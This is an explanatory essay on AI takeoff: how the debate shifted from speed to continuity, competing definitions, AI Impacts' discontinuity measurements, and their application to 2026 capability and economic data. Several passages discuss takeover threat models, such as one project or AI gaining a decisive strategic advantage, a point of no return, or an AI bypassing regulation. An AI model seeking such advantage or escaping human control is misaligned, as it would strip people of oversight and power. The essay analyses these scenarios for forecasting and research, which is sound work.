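# Continuous and discontinuous AI takeoff: the shift from speed to continuity and the competing definitions

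## How a question about speed became a question about continuity

In writing about AI, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, along with what happens in the world during that time. The literature on it is small and mostly informal, consisting of a few books, many blog posts, and some long comment threads. For about a decade, writers asked how fast takeoff would be. Since 2018, many of them have asked instead whether progress will stay on its earlier trend or break from it. In 2019 one of them, Matthew Barnett, defined "continuous takeoff" to mean that powerful AI arrives roughly as one would expect from past progress.

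A timeline is an estimate of how long it will be until advanced AI arrives, and it leaves open how the transition goes once it starts. For example, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson, an economist, put AI at least a century away, perhaps several, but expected the economy to double about every month after the transition.

The endpoints of a takeoff are vague. The glossary entry *AI Takeoff*, on the forum LessWrong, puts the start at "a certain threshold of capability", often human level, and the end at the point where the system is both superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilization. A system might meet those last two conditions years apart.

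### One system or a whole economy

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued about takeoff on a blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) republished the posts as a book. "Foom" is their word for a hard takeoff, in which a single AI improves itself so quickly that it gets far ahead of the rest of the world.

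Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, and asked whether anyone would invest in it. The company develops tools that help improve one another, and keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had the right ideas years before nearly everyone else, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, without having become radically productive even at improving its own tools. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. If this also holds for AI, no single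 project can get far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky based his case on AI improving itself. If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months with humans doing the research, he asked, what happens when the computers do it? He also argued that between chimpanzee and human intelligence, small increases must bring large gains in power, because human brains have only about four times the volume of chimpanzee brains and a very similar design, yet humans are vastly more powerful. An AI could go well beyond that fourfold increase by acquiring a thousand times more hardware.

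Speed was a side argument in the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. In a rough calculation that he called naive, Yudkowsky estimated that an AI that runs on two-gigahertz processors and takes off at all will probably need either fewer than 10^15 sequential steps (about six days) or more than 10^19 (about 160 years), since the range between is a narrow target on a logarithmic scale. In the slower case, some faster AI would get there first. Hanson said their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He put that chance below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Most of the debate was about locality, meaning whether the gains would be concentrated in one project or spread over many, and Yudkowsky suggested "Local vs. Global Takeoff" as a better title for one of Hanson's posts.

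Nobody in the 2008 debate, including Hanson, was predicting slow change. Hanson expected the first human-level machines to be "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Factories could produce ems as fast as anyone would pay for them, which would remove the main limit on growth today, the time it takes to raise and train people. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hanson guessed that an em economy would double roughly every month, compared with every fifteen years now. At that rate, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* summarises a later, more cautious statement, in which a transition of about a decade is followed by a doubling every few months or faster.

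### Bostrom's clock

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the speed question its standard form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defined takeoff as the transition from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence and classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days.

Behind the bands stood a simple model, which Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, set out for an online reading group:

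rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how much effort a given improvement takes. People supply most of the effort until what Bostrom called the crossover. After that, the system supplies most of it, and supplies more as it gets smarter. If optimization power then grows in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance stays fixed, the equation gives exponential growth. If recalcitrance also falls, each doubling takes less time than the last. Bostrom expected effort to rise steeply and recalcitrance to hold steady or drop, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely.

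Katja Grace, who wrote the summary and later the 2018 work described below, was not persuaded, for a reason that had little to do with speed. Grace gave the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. If Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement comes 1.0005 times as quickly. This feedback loop is real but negligible. To reach crossover, a project must contribute more to its own improvement than the outside world does, and more money and attention do not by themselves get it there. Grace's doubt is close to Hanson's.

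Another problem with Bostrom's bands is that they classify a transition only by its length. A two-year transition is "moderate" whether ability climbs steadily for 24 months or stays flat for 23 and jumps in the last one, even though the two cases would feel very different to a government or a rival laboratory.

### February 2018

On 23 February 2018, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress is likely to go, published *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system about as capable as a person across the whole range of intellectual work. The next day Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, published *Takeoff speeds* (2018), a long argument on the same subject. Grace (2018) announced the AI Impacts page that same day in *Will AI see sudden progress?*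 and wrote that Christiano had had "basically the same idea at the same time".

Grace began with the old worry that advanced AI might let a small group of people or machines take over the world, and complained that years of argument had changed few minds. AI Impacts instead examined an intermediate step, whether there would be a large discontinuity, meaning an advance well above what past progress would predict. It reasoned that a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to overcome all others, arguably requires one. Large discontinuities are rare in technology, so the group collected the reasons for thinking AGI would be an exception, found none compelling, and left the question open. Grace thought a takeover without a discontinuity was possible but less likely.

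One entry in that collection covers recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI), which had been central to the case for a fast takeoff. AI Impacts observed that this loop is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step goes only a little faster than the one before, though people living through it might not notice the difference if growth sped up quickly enough. A takeoff could therefore be both fast and continuous. The later essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* aims to distinguish a discontinuity from fast continuous growth, because people often confuse the two.

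Christiano argued that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so somebody will build it first. Christiano also argued that a slightly worse version of an incredibly intelligent AI would already transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military power almost as great as the better version would bring. Christiano concluded that the incredibly intelligent AI would arrive in a world its predecessors had already transformed, and thought the record of past technology supported this, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception.

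Christiano called this "slow takeoff" and proposed to test for it by how quickly world output doubles. The name can mislead, because slow takeoff in his sense means that AI has a larger effect on the world, and has it sooner, than in a fast takeoff. Believers in fast takeoff expect little to happen for a while. As Christiano described their view, growth then goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without stopping at 30%. The two sides could agree about what a superintelligent AI would do and still disagree about the years before it. This disagreement matters for planning, since a plan for a world that looks like 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage, may be useless in a world already in upheaval.

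Yudkowsky answered the essay at length three years later, in Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). He objected that "sooner" is true only if one counts back from the date when superintelligence becomes reachable, which differs between the two views. Counting forward from today, believers in slow takeoff usually expect the big effects later. This seems right, so Christiano's slogan should be read as comparing positions within a takeoff, not as a claim about timelines.

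Yudkowsky mainly disputed the second premise. A precursor with 95% of the technology need not have 95% of the effect, or even 10%. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical in Chicago, it was almost critical but produced no useful power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, contained little that was new but still broke the trend in Go. Yudkowsky also rejected the 3,000% figure, and thought growth would most likely stay near 5% a year until everyone dies. Yudkowsky's view was that one can always find something in the history that changed smoothly, but it may not be what people cared about.

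### Chimpanzees

Christiano thought the best argument against his view was the comparison with chimpanzees. Humans build reactors and fly to the Moon and chimpanzees do neither, even though the evolutionary distance between them is small. Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, roughly converted that distance into years of AI research. About seven million years separate humans from their common ancestor with chimpanzees, out of some 500 million years of animal evolution. If that whole history is scaled down to the length of AI research, which began in the mid-1950s, the seven million years become about one year. Alexander called the comparison very forced, but if AI followed the same pattern, a laboratory could go from the equivalent of a chimpanzee, which is economically worthless, to the equivalent of a human in about a year.

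Christiano answered that evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and a talent for science helps a chimpanzee little with either. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees far better at science and technology could therefore go unused for a very long time. When those changes finally evolved, the jump in ability looked enormous, but evolution had not been selecting for that ability. AI developers, by contrast, will be optimizing for usefulness all along, and will adopt easy improvements as soon as they find them. Alexander compared evolution to a company that neglects for years to set up a sales department and then opens one. Its sales leap overnight, mostly because of the earlier neglect.

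Yudkowsky did not think this answered his argument. Whatever evolution was selecting for, a fairly small number of genetic changes to a chimpanzee-like animal produced a mind that could handle nuclear physics, which no ancestor had ever been tested on. So designs exist in which a small change greatly increases generality, and AI researchers might find one before their weaker systems have had time to spread through the economy. The two arguments address slightly different questions. Christiano explains why the human case is poor evidence about a field in which people look for every gain. Yudkowsky claims only that such a jump is possible, which the human case does show, but his argument gives no reason to think a jump likely. Alexander was convinced that the analogy should carry little weight, which seems fair.

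### The reply from MIRI

MIRI's first responses in 2018 were short and mostly about what the disagreement was. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, disliked Bostrom's endpoints. He thought "human-level" was a bad concept and "superintelligence" was too low a bar for judging whether one project could stop all the others. He also doubted that the argument with Christiano should be about whether takeoff would take months or years. He thought the better question was whether, before AGI, there would be systems nearly as good as AGI in every strategically important capability. The dispute with Hanson was instead about whether AGI would be a distinct piece of software invented at a particular time and place.

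The numbers in that exchange support Bensinger. He often described MIRI's position as the claim that AGI destroys or saves the world within five years of its development. Christiano, the advocate of slow takeoff, expected months rather than years between AI that is better than humans at everything and a full technological singularity. The two intervals start and end at different points, so the statements are compatible. But anyone comparing them by clock time alone would have wrongly concluded that Christiano expected the faster takeoff.

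Bensinger's colleague Nate Soares also objected to the new vocabulary. Bensinger's *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity* relays his remark that people usually applied the label "discontinuity" to misreadings of his view. Soares mainly meant that different teams would build systems in different ways, and that some of those systems would improve along much steeper curves than anything before them, rather than that a system's ability would leap while it was learning. AlphaZero, for example, learned faster than its predecessor AlphaGo because its makers had rebuilt the older design, but there was no great break in AlphaZero's own learning curve.

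Grace replied that this was close to what she had meant all along. She usually used "discontinuity" to mean one system doing much better than the system before it, and a leap during training mattered to her only if it produced that result. By her definition, Soares's steep new curve counts as a discontinuity if the finished system performs far above the trend set by earlier systems. To judge that, one has to specify what is being measured and what the earlier trend was.

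## Continuity as staying on the trend: Barnett's definition and how a jump is measured

Matthew Barnett wrote *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) because he suspected that much of the argument about takeoff came from people misreading each other. He calls a takeoff continuous if powerful AI develops roughly as one would have expected "by extrapolating from past progress". He then adds, with the words "That is", that no single project ever jumps ahead and builds an AI much more competent than anything before it.

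AI can depart from its trend without any one project pulling ahead, although the "That is" suggests that the two parts of the definition mean the same thing. Suppose five laboratories have systems that gain 10 points a year on some test. A university group then publishes a new training method, all five adopt it in the same month, and every system gains 40 points. AI is now about four years ahead of its trend, yet no laboratory has pulled away from the others. The reverse case is harder to construct, because a project that builds something far better than every earlier system also pushes the record far above its trend, unless the record had always moved in leaps of that size. The trend condition is therefore the stricter test of continuity. The condition about projects reflects Barnett's view that the time from AGI to superintelligence mattered less than whether one project could gain capabilities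 that were highly unusual by past standards.

Many people called Barnett's position "slow" or "soft" takeoff. He disliked both names because continuous progress can be quick. His example was generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to make images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from fake ones. In 2014 they produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 the faces were nearly photorealistic. Each paper in between made small improvements on the last and used more computing power. Barnett added that high-definition video from a GAN in late 2019 would have been surprising, since GAN video was still limited to simple, low-resolution clips. The example illustrates continuous progress but doesn't measure it, because Barnett gives no score for the quality of the faces.

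Another misconception was that self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good expected to cause an "intelligence explosion", must break the trend. Barnett answered, much as Christiano had, that a slightly worse machine will exist first, so the new one will have only a modest advantage over humanity and its existing machines combined. He also rejected the reply that even a modest advantage compounds exponentially. Economies grow exponentially too, he wrote, and the same argument would apply to anything with a positive feedback loop.

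A commenter objected that the worry was about growth faster than exponential. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. In the simplest kind of hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so if the first takes eight years, the next ones take four, two and one, and the curve goes to infinity after sixteen years. Barnett accepted that people who argued this way had understood the distinction. But he doubted that growth would stay faster than exponential for long, because most systems with a feedback loop do not grow hyperbolically. The commenter pointed out that many growth curves are faster than exponential but slower than hyperbolic.

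Barnett's reply is about whether such growth will happen, not whether it would count as continuous. Under his definition, continuity depends on the earlier trend. If earlier progress was already hyperbolic, extrapolating it predicts the explosion, so the explosion would count as continuous.

Sammy Martin addressed this in *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* (February 2020). Martin calls progress discontinuous if it switches to a new growth mode, which would appear as a sudden jump in what AI can do or in how quickly it improves. Progress is fast but continuous if a single steep curve, such as a hyperbola, fits the whole period. For example, world output over the last 10,000 years fits a hyperbola, and the industrial revolution lies on that curve even though it looks sudden on a scale of millennia. Martin conceded to a commenter that whether an AI boom counts as continuous may depend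 on whether one thinks the world is still on the hyperbola or left it long ago.

### Counting a jump in years

To say how far something has departed from its trend, one needs a unit, and AI Impacts uses years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure, which comes down to four steps:

1. Choose a metric, such as the cotton one worker can clean in a day, and collect its record values over time.
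2. At each new record, decide what shape the trend had taken until then, and how fast it was rising.
3. Extrapolate that trend from the previous record to the date of the new one.
4. Work out how many more years the trend would have needed to reach the new value.

On a straight-line trend, the last step is to divide the new record's excess over the trend by the trend's yearly increase. If the record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, the trend would have reached 610 today. A new record of 800 is 190 above that, so it has come 95 years early.

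On an exponential trend the calculation uses logarithms. After n more years, the expected value will have grown by a factor of e^(g × n), where g is the continuous growth rate. Setting the result equal to the actual value and solving for n gives

years ahead = ln(actual / expected) / g

A jump of a given size puts a result fewer years ahead when the trend grows faster. If the trend rises 10% a year, g is ln(1.10), or about 0.095, and a result three times the expected value is about 11.5 years ahead. If the trend doubles every year, the same result is only about 1.6 years ahead.

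AI Impacts calls a jump "substantial" if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and "large" if it equals at least a hundred. The result depends heavily on how the researchers judge the previous trend. They assume a straight line or an exponential unless the data clearly show something else, and when in doubt they favor the exponential. After one jump they keep the old trend, but after two in a row they usually start a new, faster one. They leave out points with fewer than two earlier values, since these have no trend to depart from. They also don't count a catch-up after a long pause, because a century's worth of progress that arrives at once after a century of none is exactly on trend.

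### Ten events in 38 trends

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped, some through a bounty, and examined 38 trends. (Grace's 2020 blog post, *Discontinuous progress in history*, gives the number as both 37 and 38.) *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists 88 jumps of at least ten years, 39 of them over a century. Many occurred in data so sparse or noisy that some points would be expected to miss the best-guess line. So a researcher also judged each jump, calling it "robust" if it clearly departed from an established trend.

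Ten events produced a robust jump of more than a century:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship Great Eastern
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the first intercontinental missile
- a ceramic that superconducts at unusually high temperatures

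Of the 38 trends, 12 contained at least one such jump. This is a high estimate for technology in general, because AI Impacts looked for trends that might have jumped. *A prior for technological discontinuities* separately found 12 "big" jumps in 50 technologies. The post assumes that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives a rate of 4 in 50.

Grace warned that some of the data were unreliable and that the methods involved many judgments, but would be surprised if closer work added or removed more than three of the ten events. Some details have changed between accounts. AI Impacts had earlier described a 2007 jump in computer chess of just over five years, while Grace's post describes a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend, and both fall short of the ten-year threshold. Image recognition, the other AI trend in the study, had no substantial jump, though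 its trend covered only two earlier years of competition data.

Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of them at least one of these changes came with a jump. For example, the Pyramid of Djoser was the first of five record-breaking pyramids within about a century. If this pattern is real, a jump is a reason to expect further fast progress. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that someone should check.

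### Choosing the curve and the metric

The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts had no full record of the world's largest ships, so it compared the Great Eastern with the Royal Navy's biggest warships, which had been nearly as large as the largest ships of any kind. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, and the Great Eastern was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, depending on how one measures size. By the usual standard, it was a large discontinuity from the exponential trend but barely a substantial one from the hyperbola.

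The hyperbola fits the earlier data better, but it predicted ships of unlimited size by the late 1860s. Apparently, nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years. A curve can fit past data well and still predict the future badly, which is a problem for a definition based on extrapolation. The problem is worse for Martin's category of fast but continuous growth, where the curve is usually a hyperbola.

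The choice of metric matters just as much. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, was more than 2,000 years ahead of the trend for sending a short message. Yet it took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per unit of weight. But AI Impacts found no clear progress in explosive power per dollar, though its evidence on cost was weak.

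This difficulty underlies Yudkowsky's complaint that one can always find something in the history that changed smoothly. The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best ocean liner. Aeroplanes had been gaining speed and range for sixteen years, but their speed could not affect the Atlantic record until their range reached about 1,600 miles. The record therefore jumped even though aircraft had improved steadily. AI Impacts points out that one can also invent a metric that is sure to jump, such as the weekly deliveries of seltzer to Grace's street.

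One of Martin's commenters imagined a program that gains total power within a millisecond, and someone who afterwards insists that the improvement was continuous, just very fast. The commenter asked what evidence could settle the question. Martin suggested looking at how the system had improved, and in particular whether earlier systems had fizzled out when they tried to design better ones. But Martin also said that the distinction made more sense for predictions than for understanding the past. This seems right, and it suggests a partial answer to Yudkowsky. People should name the metric and the curve before the event, though they may still choose a metric that turns out not to matter.

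### The measure applied to 2026

One can now apply this method to a general index of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, made by the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Epoch found that the best score had risen linearly since September 2024, by about 14 points a year. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, according to Epoch's newsletter two days later. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so the increase was five points, or about four months of progress at the usual rate.

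Strictly, though, the method requires the value that the trend predicted for that date. Epoch's trend line, based on data from the start of September, reaches about 167.9 on 9 November. Fable 5.2 was 6.1 points above it, or about five months ahead. AI Impacts would start from the previous record and subtract the time since it was set, which gives less than four months. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra already shared first place by 23 October.

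Even five months may be mostly noise, because the top of Epoch's 90% prediction interval for that week was also about 174. The index also shifts. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave that model 166, three points below its score in November.

The ten-year threshold is of little use here. The trend rises 14 points a year, so a model would have to score 140 points above it to meet the threshold, while the whole rise from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2 is 48 points.

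The result depends heavily on the baseline. Epoch fits a separate line to the models that came before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. That line rises by only about 6 points a year and would reach about 146 in November 2026, which puts Fable 5.2 more than four years ahead of it. Most of that lead built up gradually, because the slope became steeper with reasoning models. When OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first of them, came out in September 2024, it was about 4 points above the older line, or seven to eight months ahead. Under Martin's definition, a sudden change of slope is a discontinuity, whereas AI Impacts' method would count only the modest jump at the start.

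The arrival of reasoning models also comes close to the case in which only one of Barnett's two conditions holds. By the end of February 2025, DeepSeek and Anthropic both had reasoning models within three points of OpenAI's best. AI as a whole had moved to a steeper trend line, but no single project was far ahead of the others.

Even the change in slope depends on what one measures. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola, to four metrics and checked how well each predicted later results. Three metrics, mostly about mathematics and programming, showed a clear acceleration. A pair of straight lines did best on these overall, but several accelerating curves did nearly as well. A single straight line did best on the fourth metric, in which models get no outside tools and only five attempts to submit working code.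 Epoch cautioned that it had only about a year of earlier data for this metric.

Scores on individual tests can rise much faster than the index. ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3, reported at its launch in March 2026 that the leading models scored under 1%. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb". This doesn't establish a discontinuity, because in March the test had no past trend to extrapolate. Over the same eight months, the record on Epoch's index rose from about 159 to 174, a little more than a year's progress at the usual rate.

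The size of one project's lead also depends on the metric. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra scored 17 points lower on these tasks.

Mathematics has a much longer record. In "Quantifying the mathocalypse", a post from December 2026, djbinder counted 32 of the 100 open problems that papers mention most often as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than in all of 1992 to 2025, when the average was less than one a year. The six months were more than 33 years ahead of the trend if the baseline is that average, but only about seven and a half years ahead if it is the best earlier year, which had four. The, latter figure is below AI Impacts' threshold. The long average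 seems the fairer baseline, since a record year is unusual by definition. However, the 32 results did not arrive as one event, and AI Impacts' practice of starting a new trend after two jumps in a row would make the later results count for much less.

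## Calendar time, economic output and the number of leading projects: definitions that disagree

When Barnett asked people what they meant by "slow" or "fast" takeoff, their answers were often not what he had expected. In February 2020 he collected all the definitions he knew of in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*. Most of them measure one of these things:

- how far AI departs from its earlier trend (Barnett's own continuous takeoff)
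- how much calendar time passes between two levels of ability (Bostrom's bands)
- how fast the world economy grows, or how much of it AI runs
- whether one project gets far ahead of the rest (the dispute between Yudkowsky and Hanson)

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, summarised Barnett's list with three axes: locality, clock time, and the trend in world output. On the output axis, steady exponential growth means no takeoff, even if superintelligent AI arrives. If the doubling time shrinks smoothly, the takeoff is slow, gradual or continuous, and if growth breaks sharply from its trend, the takeoff is hard or discontinuous. This summary is simpler, but it merges Barnett's trend condition with economic growth, even though AI could stay on its own trend while world output leaves the trend it had followed for a century.

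Barnett uses "no takeoff" for the view that AI will never push economic growth to a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year. He names the philosopher William MacAskill as a notable sceptic of takeoff. People who hold this view can still expect superintelligent computers. Growth has slowed since the 1960s despite personal computers and the internet.

Eric Drexler expects AI to consist of many separate services, with specialised systems doing each task better before any single system can do a wide range of them. He also treats self-improvement as a matter of degree, from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help. Technology already contributes to its own improvement, so on this view the question is how much of that work a single system will take over.

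Tobias Baumann's *A framework for thinking about AI timescales* proposes measuring takeoff by the share of the world economy that autonomous AI systems account for. The length of a takeoff is then the time this share takes to rise from, say, 10% to 90%. Baumann did not want to measure from the arrival of "human-level" AI, because machines are much better at some tasks than at others. By the time an AI matches people at its worst task, it will be far ahead of them at most others, so human-level AI would mark the end of the transition. Baumann's measure still requires deciding how much output to credit to AI when people and machines work together.

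Baumann also doubted that calendar time is the right unit. If everything is already moving 20 times faster when powerful AI arrives, a year will contain far more change than it does now. Economic time is measured in doublings of the economy. Output currently doubles about every 20 years, so a transition during which it quadruples takes 40 years of economic time, even if it lasts only two calendar years. Political time similarly measures shifts in the relative power of people, institutions and values.

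### The doubling test

Christiano's definition is the most precise in the catalogue. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. A four-year doubling means average growth of 18.9% a year, compared with 100% for a one-year doubling. Christiano expected the same order at other scales, such as an eight-year doubling (9.1% a year) before a two-year doubling (41.4%).

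One reader noticed that the word "before" is ambiguous. If it only means "starting earlier", every takeoff counts as slow. For example, suppose the economy never shrinks, and doubles during 2040. It has then also at least doubled between the start of 2037 and the end of 2040, and that four-year interval started first. The reader assumed that the four-year interval must end before the one-year interval starts, which is surely what Christiano meant.

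AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) applied this strict version to estimates of historical world output. It checked whether each doubling in n years followed a completed doubling in 4n years or less, and found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled between 4000 and 3000 BC, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture, apparently without an earlier doubling in 24,000 years, but the records are sparse. By this standard even the industrial revolution was slow, and a fast AI takeoff would be the first such exception in about 5,000 years.

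Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including large military advantages. He expected AI that is merely very powerful to bring annual growth of perhaps 50%, years before growth reached 100%.

Daniel Kokotajlo, corresponding author on the AI Impacts check, came to think that economic output was a poor measure of takeoff. In a 2020 essay, he argued that the event that matters is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could happen before growth speeds up. For example, the first very capable AI might cost a million dollars a day to run, which is too expensive for automating ordinary jobs but affordable for a political faction that wants a brilliant strategist. Speeding up the whole economy also requires designing and testing products and building factories, which could take longer than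 seizing power.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 Europeans ruled much of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, both very fast by earlier standards. Kokotajlo accepted that this weakened the example. But someone who watched only world output could still have missed the change, because early growth was concentrated in a few countries.

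Kokotajlo wanted to define slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return: whether smaller failures give warning, whether people take the risk seriously, whether there are many projects and many kinds of AI, and whether the world is already in upheaval. These conditions are closer to what planners care about but much harder to measure. Christiano was not persuaded and, according to Kokotajlo, still expected economic growth to speed up first, partly because companies would be able to develop and deploy AI products much faster than earlier products.

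Yudkowsky raised a different objection in Yudkowsky and Christiano. He was happy to predict that world output would not double over four years before it doubled within one, if an AI consuming the solar system in a few days counts as the one-year doubling. He thought regulation and slow adoption would hold growth down until an AI was powerful enough to bypass them. His example was vaccines, which people could already design in a day but which took far longer to reach the public.

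The way output adds up different goods is also a problem. A commenter imagined that AI makes half of a fixed basket of goods far cheaper and hardly changes the price of the other half. If the first half becomes ten times cheaper, the basket costs 55% of its old price, and if ten thousand times cheaper, just over 50%. Measured output would differ little between two very different levels of technology.

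So far AI has had little effect on measured output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building and equipping data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom. These are total increases after about two years of unusually high spending, not annual growth rates. Spending above the earlier trend reached 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which counts towards other countries' output. Christiano's test concerns world output, so the US figure misses part of the effect.

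Furman's estimate covers the building of AI but not any gain from using it. He sees signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also found only small effects on productivity. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses "takeoff" to mean explosive economic growth. It follows 12 indicators and reports no decisive evidence of such growth. Two of the indicators count as strong evidence, but both continue long upward trends. Measured by economic output, takeoff has hardly begun, even though Epoch's index of AI ability has been rising faster since 2024.

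### One future under several definitions

*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* raises a more basic problem with Christiano's test. If AI starts as a tiny part of the economy and grows much faster than the rest, it will barely affect total output until it is nearly as large as everything else. Total output then rises sharply, although AI may have improved steadily for years.

Suppose AI produces 1% of world output and its output quadruples every year, as it has for some time, while the other 99% grows by 3% a year.

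| Year | AI | Everything else | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 | 100 | |
| 1 | 4 | 102 | 106 | 6% |
| 2 | 16 | 105 | 121 | 14% |
| 3 | 64 | 108 | 172 | 42% |
| 4 | 256 | 111 | 367 | 113% |

The first one-year doubling starts at about year 2.85. Output is then about 160, compared with about 96 four years earlier, so it has grown by a factor of only 1.67. The growth rate has been rising throughout, so output had not doubled in any earlier four-year interval either, and the takeoff is fast by Christiano's test.

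By Barnett's trend condition, the scenario is continuous because AI output follows its past trend exactly. If the condition is applied to total output instead, the scenario is not continuous, because by year 4 the total is about 40 years ahead of a 3% trend. Shah's output axis would probably make this a gradual takeoff, since the doubling time shrinks smoothly, so two definitions based on the same economic figures disagree.

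The table does not show how long AI takes to go from human level to superintelligence, and Bostrom would call the takeoff moderate if that took two years. It also does not show who owns the AI, and the takeoff isn't local if 40 equally good projects share the output.

If the same growth rates continue, AI's share on Baumann's measure passes 10% shortly before year 1.8 and reaches 90% at about year 5. This rise takes 3.2 calendar years. Total output grows almost tenfold over that period, which is 3.3 doublings, or about 66 years of economic time at today's pace.

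Christiano replied to the essay with a similar calculation. If AI can perfectly substitute for human labor, total output is AI output plus human output, and the boundary between fast and slow takeoff lies near the point where AI output triples each year. In the example above, tripling instead of quadrupling delays the first one-year doubling to about year 4.3. By then, output has already more than doubled over four years, growing by a factor of 2.19, so the takeoff is slow. The switch from slow to fast comes when AI output grows by a factor of about 3.2 a year. AI's starting share doesn't affect this, because a smaller share only shifts the whole timeline later.

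People living through the two versions might struggle to tell them apart, so we learn little from a result near the boundary. Christiano's own estimates seem to illustrate this. He gave fast takeoff a 30% chance when he proposed the test and later raised this to between 40% and 50%, but by then nearly all of that probability was on futures close to the boundary. He put the chance of a much more abrupt takeoff below 10%.

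Christiano thought AI output was already growing more than threefold a year, and gave several reasons why takeoff might still be slow. People and machines may produce more together than they would separately, which would bring economic gains earlier. AI research also needs computers and experiments, so more AI labor would not speed it up in proportion, and investment cannot keep growing at its recent pace. On the other hand, AI systems may work mostly on AI research, which would speed up progress while their share of the economy is still small. He thought the result might depend on how one values that research compared with other work.

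### Locality and continuity

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, Barnett argued that a country or company could pull far ahead in AI without any sudden leap. His example of an unequal but continuous change was the rifle. In the industrial era, western European countries that could manufacture rifles had a large advantage over countries that couldn't, and used it to conquer much of the world. But as far as he could tell, no single invention had suddenly made the rifle extremely useful. Rifles became a little more accurate each decade.

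One project can end up far ahead of another just by improving at a faster rate for long enough. If two projects start equal and one improves by 50% a year while the other improves by 20%, the first will be more than nine times better after ten years. Both stay on trend, so the example fits the part of Barnett's definition about extrapolation. It fits the part about no project jumping ahead only if "jump" means a sudden move.

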